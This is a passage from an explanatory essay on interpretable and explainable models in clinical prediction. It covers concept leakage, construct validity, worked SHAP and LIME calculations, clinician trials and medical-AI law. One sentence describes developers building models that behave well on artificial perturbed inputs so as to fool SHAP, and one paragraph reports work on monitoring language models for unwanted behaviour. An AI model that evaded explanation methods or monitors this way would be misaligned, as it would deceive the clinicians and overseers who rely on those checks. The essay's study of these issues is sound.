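Parisini and colleagues add that models with CLIP scores behave like sequentially trained ones, which leak. The Facebook model is of this kind, so its "sad person" score may also carry information about age, lighting or picture quality. The score's weight would then partly reflect those features.

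They advise developers to begin with the true concept values and fit several prediction steps, from a weighted sum to a complex network. If none of them predicts well, the list of concepts is incomplete, and developers can either find more concepts or give up the approach. Yes/no scores and independent training remove most of the remaining leakage. Parisini and colleagues regard such models as free of leakage by definition, whereas Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts captured a surprising amount about the images. Both can be true, because the answer to a meaningless yes/no question contains nothing beyond what the question asks for, but it can still improve prediction without explaining anything.

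Newer work has produced more tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models (2026)* shuffles the concept labels among the training images before the network learns to score them, so that the labels contain no information about the image or the outcome. If the retrained model still predicts well, information is leaking. In this test, an earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly, and the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. *CBM-Bench (2026)*, a set of standard tests, measures leakage and "purity", which is high when each true concept has one score that matches it clearly better than the others do. A good result on one measure can still mislead. In *Measuring What Matters (2026)*, three designs had leakage scores of 0.05 to 0.11. A fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts.

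*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a strict bottleneck therefore makes predictions worse. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and its predictions still improve when an expert corrects the concept scores, and it recommends training models to predict well from fully corrected concepts. That standard is reasonable for a tool meant to predict accurately with human corrections, but it doesn't suit research on a theory. Espinosa Zarlenga correctly points out that a model without leakage also cannot explain everything when concepts are missing, but its weights at least describe the concepts it has. In a leaky model, some of the effect of a missing concept appears under another concept's name.

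### Whether a "sad person" score measures sadness

A score can be free of leakage and still not measure what its name suggests. Connecting CLIP's score for "sad person" to the theory requires four assumptions, each of which could be wrong. The score should be high when the person in the photo looks sad, a person who looks sad should be sad, the person in the photo should be the one who posted it, and a few photos should reflect how that person usually feels. The second assumption fails if, for example, someone posts an unsmiling portrait because it looks stylish.

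Psychologists test a score's construct validity by checking whether it correlates strongly with other measures of the same thing and weakly with measures of different things. Suppose researchers had several people rate 500 of the photos and got these invented correlations.

| "Sad person" score compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Viewers' ratings of how sad the person looks | 0.45 |
| Darkness of the photo | 0.60 |
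| Poster's answers to a questionnaire on low mood | 0.10 |

Such a score would mostly measure darkness. It might still predict suicide risk, and its weight would be a correct part of the calculation, but the weight would not be evidence about sadness. Agreement with viewers would not be enough either, because the theory is about how the poster feels, and only the questionnaire measures that.

Accurate prediction cannot show that a score measures the intended construct. A high AUC shows that something in the score is associated with the outcome. If the construct should be only weakly related to the outcome, very accurate prediction may even be a reason to doubt the score. The same applies to a language model's yes/no answers. Its answer to whether a patient is a burden on the family might reflect how much care the patient needs, whereas the interpersonal theory concerns the patient's own belief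 about being a burden.

### How SHAP and LIME explain a black box

When the model is a black box, we cannot be sure even how it calculates its predictions, because SHAP and LIME only approximate the calculation. To see what these methods do, suppose a black box predicts the risk of death from three yes/no inputs and gives the following predictions.

| Fever | Low blood pressure | Over 80 | Predicted risk |
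|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 5% |
| Yes | No | No | 9% |
| No | Yes | No | 15% |
| No | No | Yes | 11% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 39% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 15% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 45% |

A patient with all three has a predicted risk of 45%, and SHAP divides the 40 points between 5% and 45% among the inputs:

1. Start with every input switched off, at 5%.
2. Switch the inputs on one at a time, and record how much each one changes the prediction.
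3. Repeat this for all six possible orders, and average the changes for each input.

Fever adds 4 points if it is added before low blood pressure and 24 if it is added after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so fever gets (3 × 4 + 3 × 24) / 6 = 14 points. Low blood pressure adds 10 or 30, for an average of 20. Age always adds 6. The three contributions add up to 40, as the SHAP method requires.

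LIME looks for a simple formula that imitates the black box near this patient:

1. Create variations of the patient by switching inputs off.
2. Get the black box's prediction for each variation.
3. Give more importance to variations that resemble the patient. Here each switched-off input cuts the importance to a quarter.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the predictions, and report its weights.

The result is 20 points for fever, 26 for low blood pressure and 6 for age. SHAP and LIME agree on age, but LIME gives fever much more weight. Both explain the same prediction, and neither has made an error. They differ on fever because it matters more in patients with low blood pressure. LIME concentrates on cases like this patient's, while SHAP also counts orders in which the blood pressure is still normal. If LIME gave all eight variations equal importance, its weights would match SHAP's here.

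SHAP values also depend on what "switched off" means. With real data, it usually means replacing the input with values from a set of comparison patients. If all of those patients were under 80 and had low blood pressure but no fever, the starting point would be 15%, and SHAP would assign 24 points to fever, 6 to age and none to low blood pressure. A doctor who saw only the bar chart might conclude that this patient's blood pressure was harmless.

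Neither method shows that fever and low blood pressure together add 20 points beyond their separate effects, which is the most useful fact about this black box. Real models also have too many inputs to test every combination, so both methods often work from samples, and LIME's answer can change from one run to the next. The artificial patients can also be impossible, such as one on a ventilator who is not in intensive care. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that behaves well on artificial patients and badly on real ones. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge such attacks on SHAP and conclude that the method should avoid unrealistic patients.

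### The "false hope" dispute

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that explanations of this kind are unsuitable for decisions about individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues describe the objection, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for the patient at hand, so they fall back on intuition. A heat map over a kidney shows which area influenced the network's output, but not whether the network responded to the kidney's shape or to an irrelevant mark in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour. For safety, they would rely on thorough internal and external validation, and they warn against requiring explainability for clinical use.

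Babic and colleagues make a related objection in *Beware explanations from AI in health care (2021)*, that an explanation added afterwards gives people a false impression that they understand the black box better. They call this "ersatz understanding" in a passage quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists similar faults, including unstable explanations and limited fidelity to the model.

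Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument about individual patients applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. In a health record, body mass index and glucose have clear meanings, so a clinician can judge whether it makes sense that they raised a patient's predicted risk. Clinicians can also report reasons that look strange, which may reveal a fault that affects many patients. On misuse, they compare explanations to p-values, which researchers often misunderstand but still use.

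The reply partly answers the objection, because named inputs make it clear what an explanation refers to. But the inputs in the fever and blood pressure example were also named, and its explanations still differed by six points. A clinician who sees one bar chart cannot tell that another method would have produced a different one. This seems a good reason not to use SHAP or LIME to justify a decision about one patient.

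However, external validation can also miss errors. A model that gave immune-suppressing drugs a weight of −0.55 would pass at every hospital that sends such patients straight to intensive care. Someone has to notice that the weight makes no sense, and SHAP averages over many patients or a readable formula could help. The case for explanations is therefore strongest during development, when the people checking them have time to compare methods and test their suspicions on the model.

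*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has shifted its research on the internal activity of language models from seeking a full account of their mechanisms to developing uses that could be practical within 18 months, such as monitoring models for unwanted behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's tools, which translates that activity into readable text and has helped auditors diagnose problems. The tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the text can suggest what to check but can't be treated as a record of the model's calculation.

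### What would support the theory

None of these methods tests the theory behind a model's inputs, but four further checks can. The easiest is to compare the theory's concepts with placebo concepts. Concepts from a rival theory are a harder test than placebos because they are also about suicide. If they predict as well as the original theory's concepts, the data do not favour either theory.

Researchers can also write down the theory's predictions before they see the outcomes. The sign of a weight is a weak prediction, because nearly any theory of suicide would give loneliness a positive weight. The interpersonal theory makes a more distinctive claim, that the danger lies in feeling both disconnected and like a burden. Suppose the risk is 2% for people with neither feeling and each feeling alone doubles the odds. A weighted sum then predicts a risk of 7.5% for people with both. A strong version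 of the theory predicts a higher risk, and only a model with a pair term could show the excess. The Facebook model could not, because it had no pair terms and no score for burdensomeness. Without predictions made in advance, researchers can also find an explanation for whichever sign appears, as when Badian and colleagues suggested that both selfies and photos of old people might indicate loneliness.

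Replication repeats the study on new people with the same questions, wording and cut-offs. It should reproduce the direction and approximate size of the weights as well as the AUC, since a model can keep its AUC while its weights change completely. Replication is most informative at a place with different practices. If loneliness has a similar weight in a helpline's chats, a household survey and hospital notes, that weight is unlikely to result from how one organisation selects or treats people.

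Only an intervention can directly test whether loneliness causes suicidal thoughts. Researchers cannot assign people to be lonely, but they can randomly offer half of a group a programme that helps people build friendships, then measure loneliness, suicidal thoughts and the model's loneliness score in everyone. If loneliness and suicidal thoughts both fall, the causal claim gains support. If loneliness falls but suicidal thoughts do not, the result counts against the theory. If people report less loneliness but the score stays the same, the score is failing to detect the change. Such a trial is expensive, because detecting a fall in the share of people at high suicide risk from 11% to 8% would take about 3,000 people, more than three times as many as the Facebook study had.

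## Checking whether clinicians decide better with the explanation

Randomised experiments can test explanations as well as theories. A hospital may show doctors the reasons for a predicted risk to help them follow good predictions and reject bad ones. An accurate model with a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee this, because doctors may ignore the explanation, misread it or trust it too much. To find out whether the explanation helps, researchers have to compare the decisions doctors make with and without it.

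### Designing the comparison

A useful experiment compares participants' decisions under at least three conditions: without help, with the model's prediction alone, and with the prediction and its explanation. Studies that leave out the prediction-only condition cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The model must also be wrong on some cases, because catching errors is a main reason for showing clinicians an explanation.

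*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) classifies each decision by whether the person or the model was closer to the truth. Reliance is appropriate if the person relied on the model when it was better or ignored it when it was worse. Ignoring a better model is under-reliance, and relying on a worse one is over-reliance.

An average over all cases can hide over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If the advice were right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 63.9% to 67.2%, even though participants had become only more willing to follow the advice, not better at judging it. If the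 advice were right less than about a third of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy.

Practice can also distort the results. If everyone sees the explanation last, they may improve because they have seen more cases. Researchers can vary the order or use separate groups, as in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with 101 radiologists. Separate groups usually require more participants.

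Another useful condition is a deliberately wrong explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested this in ten cases by keeping the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffling the explanation, so that inputs appeared next to contributions that belonged to other inputs. The doctors were not told. If doctors decide equally well with shuffled and real explanations, the content of the explanation is not helping them. Placebo concepts test a theory in the same way.

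### A biased model and its heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment with biased models in *JAMA* in 2023. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants made diagnoses for patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that each saw nine cases. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

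The clinicians alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with the heat map. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, for example by predicting a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density but recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which Healthcare Dive reports was not a significant improvement. The loss from a biased model with heat maps was still about twice the gain from an ordinary one.

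A clinician who saw a highlighted area of bone had to recognise thin bones as a sign of age and then work out that the model was using age as a shortcut. In a readable formula, the same bias would appear as a large weight for being 80 or over, which a doctor could question immediately. That may make readable models safer, but a busy doctor can also overlook a weight, and the experiment didn't include a readable model.

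### Later experiments with clinicians

Two later experiments used the three-condition design. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the first, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, with a prediction, and with a prediction and a heat map. In the second, Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images in each of the three conditions. The explanations in that experiment compared parts of each image with images from the training data. In the table, the percentages for Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians are the published changes added to the 73% baseline.

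| Participants | Measure | Unaided | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary model | Correct diagnoses | 73% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | Correct diagnoses | 73% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Neurosurgeons | Correct readings | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Sonographers and registrar | Average error (lower is better) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

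For the neurosurgeons, the heat map's extra benefit amounts to about seven of 875 readings and was not significant.

The drop in the sonographers' error from 15.7 to 14.3 days was also far from significant. Ten participants are too few to detect such a small change, and the statistical test treated the stages as if different people had taken part, which made it less sensitive. Because the explanation always came last, practice might account for some of the drop. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the participants would have done better by copying it. They had no training in judging fetal age by eye, so the task was unlike their normal work.

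Participants also varied widely around the average. Two agreed with the model on every image, with or without explanations. A third agreed with it on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while a fourth went from 97% to 69%. People who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

Two other experiments are closer to clinical risk scores. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for surgery before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation, and doctors accepted it most readily with both. The researchers scored acceptance from 0, for no change, to 1, for adopting the advice completely.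 Senior doctors averaged 0.34 with the advice alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation as well. These scores measure how far doctors moved towards the advice, which improves their decisions only if the advice is good.

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues tested mortality predictions that came without explanations. The predictions made clinicians' prognoses more accurate, especially when shown as absolute risks, but didn't change key decisions about referring patients to palliative care or planning future care with them. The head-injury decision aid also improved understanding without reducing scans. An explanation may likewise improve a clinician's estimate of risk without changing treatment.

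### Explanations for experts and for the public

The effect of an explanation may depend on what the reader already knows. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested skin diagnosis with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the main figures. When the AI was right, written explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the prediction alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. The explanations also made lay people more confident, often in wrong answers.

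Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not significant. The explanations made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Lead author Orson Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

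Expertise does not fully protect clinicians from wrong AI advice, as Jabbour and colleagues showed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that wrong recommendations substantially lowered clinicians' performance. Experienced clinicians trusted AI less as a group, but individuals often couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Explanations had mixed effects and occasionally made clinicians accept wrong advice. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, includes a more encouraging study, in which researchers varied whether the advice was correct and found that clinicians with explanations were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

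### Concept bottleneck models, emails and sparrows

In a concept bottleneck model, a user can change a named score and see whether the prediction changes, which the explanations in the experiments above did not allow. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people decide. They recruited 705 lay people through Prolific, a website for paid research, who made 6,959 decisions in two studies. Neither task was clinical. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two species of sparrow a photograph showed.

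Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. One of the four groups had no help, and another saw only the model's label. A third saw the label and six concepts, coloured blue if the model had detected them and grey if it had not. The fourth saw the same display but could switch each concept on or off, which could change the label. The email concepts included time pressure and a request to reply, and the sparrow concepts included a striped chest and a white throat.

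| Help | Emails, all | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures in the last column are calculated from the other two sparrow columns, and rounding makes them uncertain by four or five points.

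On the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and the differences between them were not significant. When the model was wrong, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts. This is the studies' best evidence that concepts help people notice a model's errors, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). People without any help did about as well on these emails as the fixed-concept group, so the concepts seem only to have offset the harm of a wrong label.

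The sparrow study did not repeat this result. Concepts helped when the model was right, but when it was wrong, people without help did best, although the differences were not significant. Overall, both groups with concepts were significantly more accurate than the group without help, while the label-only group was not. The model was right on 80% of the items by design, so someone who always copied its label would have scored 80%, only three points below the best groups.

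About a third of the people who could adjust the concepts never did so (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for sparrows). On the sparrows, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had scored wrongly and 5% of those it had scored correctly. They were right on 88% of the photos where they changed something and on 79% of the rest. On the emails, they changed 22% of the wrongly scored concepts and 9% of the correctly scored ones, but they were no more accurate when they changed something.

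Excluding the people who never adjusted a concept raised the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the label-only group (p = 0.049). This comparison is weaker than the randomised one, because the people who used the controls were probably more attentive, and equally inattentive people could not be removed from the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues think that self-selection can't fully explain the gain, since the same exclusion did not produce a comparable gain for emails. But their supplement shows that the odds of a right answer, relative to no help, rose after the exclusion in both studies, from 1.98 to 2.69 times for sparrows and from 1.65 to 2.04 times for emails.

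The help in the sparrow study might also have been more useful than it looked. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without help, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually careful.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are easy to recognise, and when people actively use the controls. The email task was familiar, and its concepts were vaguer than those in the sparrow task. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts by hand and initially agreed on 74% of the email labels, compared with 90% of the sparrow labels. The email model was also poor at detecting some concepts. In 1,000 test emails, it found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests to reply, according to the dataset's labels.

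Wrong concepts can make people reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could not correct the concepts seemed less likely to follow a correct label when more of its concepts were wrong. People who could correct them did not show this pattern. The effect was small and the data were limited.

Clinical concepts vary in the same way. A doctor can easily check whether a child lost consciousness, but two doctors may disagree about whether a patient feels like a burden. A clinical version of the experiment would need clinicians, real cases and all four groups. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier study by Furby and colleagues whose participants had expertise in dermatology, but it had no group without help and no label-only group.

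### What clinicians ask for

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands and showed them a SHAP chart, a short set of weighted rules, and a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change to a patient's data that would alter the prediction. The clinicians wanted to know about the model's background as well as its reasons for one patient. Training also appeared crucial. They worried about how the tools would fit into their work and affect their relationship with patients, and some were uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision even if they trusted the AI. Importance scores are popular with developers because they are simple, but judging by the interviews, this simplicity could make them hard to believe.

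Röber and colleagues also summarise earlier interview studies. Pathologists wanted to know how cautious a tool was and what data it had learned from. Other clinicians asked for a measure of certainty with each prediction. They found examples of similar patients less useful, because patients who seem similar can have very different outcomes.

The cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked the quick overview they got from the bars and colours of SHAP charts. Several found the axis labels unclear until someone explained them, and some wanted the chart to show normal ranges. Many approved because the charts matched their experience. One clinician said they too would have expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most. Such agreement is a weak check, because a model can use familiar inputs in the wrong way, as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

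In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians thought complicated decisions, such as diagnosing a pneumonia that resembles another lung disease, needed more explanation than allocating beds. Two suggested that junior staff needed explanations most. But if the findings on skin diagnosis apply within the medical profession, plausible but wrong explanations may also mislead junior staff most easily.

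There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians use simple scores more than complex models. All of Röber and colleagues' interviewees who discussed the subject said that their daily work involved very little AI decision support. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reviews whether machine learning models are ready to replace established risk scores in cardiac surgery. So far, the models have discriminated better but have not changed practice. But besides being readable, established scores have been around longer, staff already know them, and many work without software. To show that readability itself matters, a study would need to compare a readable model with a black-box model that hospitals introduced at the same time and in the same way.

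### What the law requires

In the United States, whether clinicians can check a recommendation helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals from device regulation only if it meets several conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Another is that it doesn't analyse medical images, so the X-ray models in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment could not have qualified, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

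The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 guidance on the exemption recommended that developers describe the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and its validation results in plain language, and point out missing or unexpected patient data. It treated software that gives a risk score for a specific disease as outside the exemption, however readable the score. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, but the condition about independent review still applies because it is part of the statute. The law does not require a readable model, and software that fails the condition can still reach the market as a regulated device.

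The European Union's AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device must be assessed by an outside body, as most diagnostic software must. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Neither article prescribes a type of model or explanation. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

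Patients have weaker rights to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it covers a separate list of uses that includes emergency triage and leaves out most medical devices. The EU's data protection law gives people safeguards when a decision is based solely on automated processing, including meaningful information about the logic involved. In most clinics a doctor formally makes the decision, which helps protect patients but can also weaken their legal claim to an explanation.
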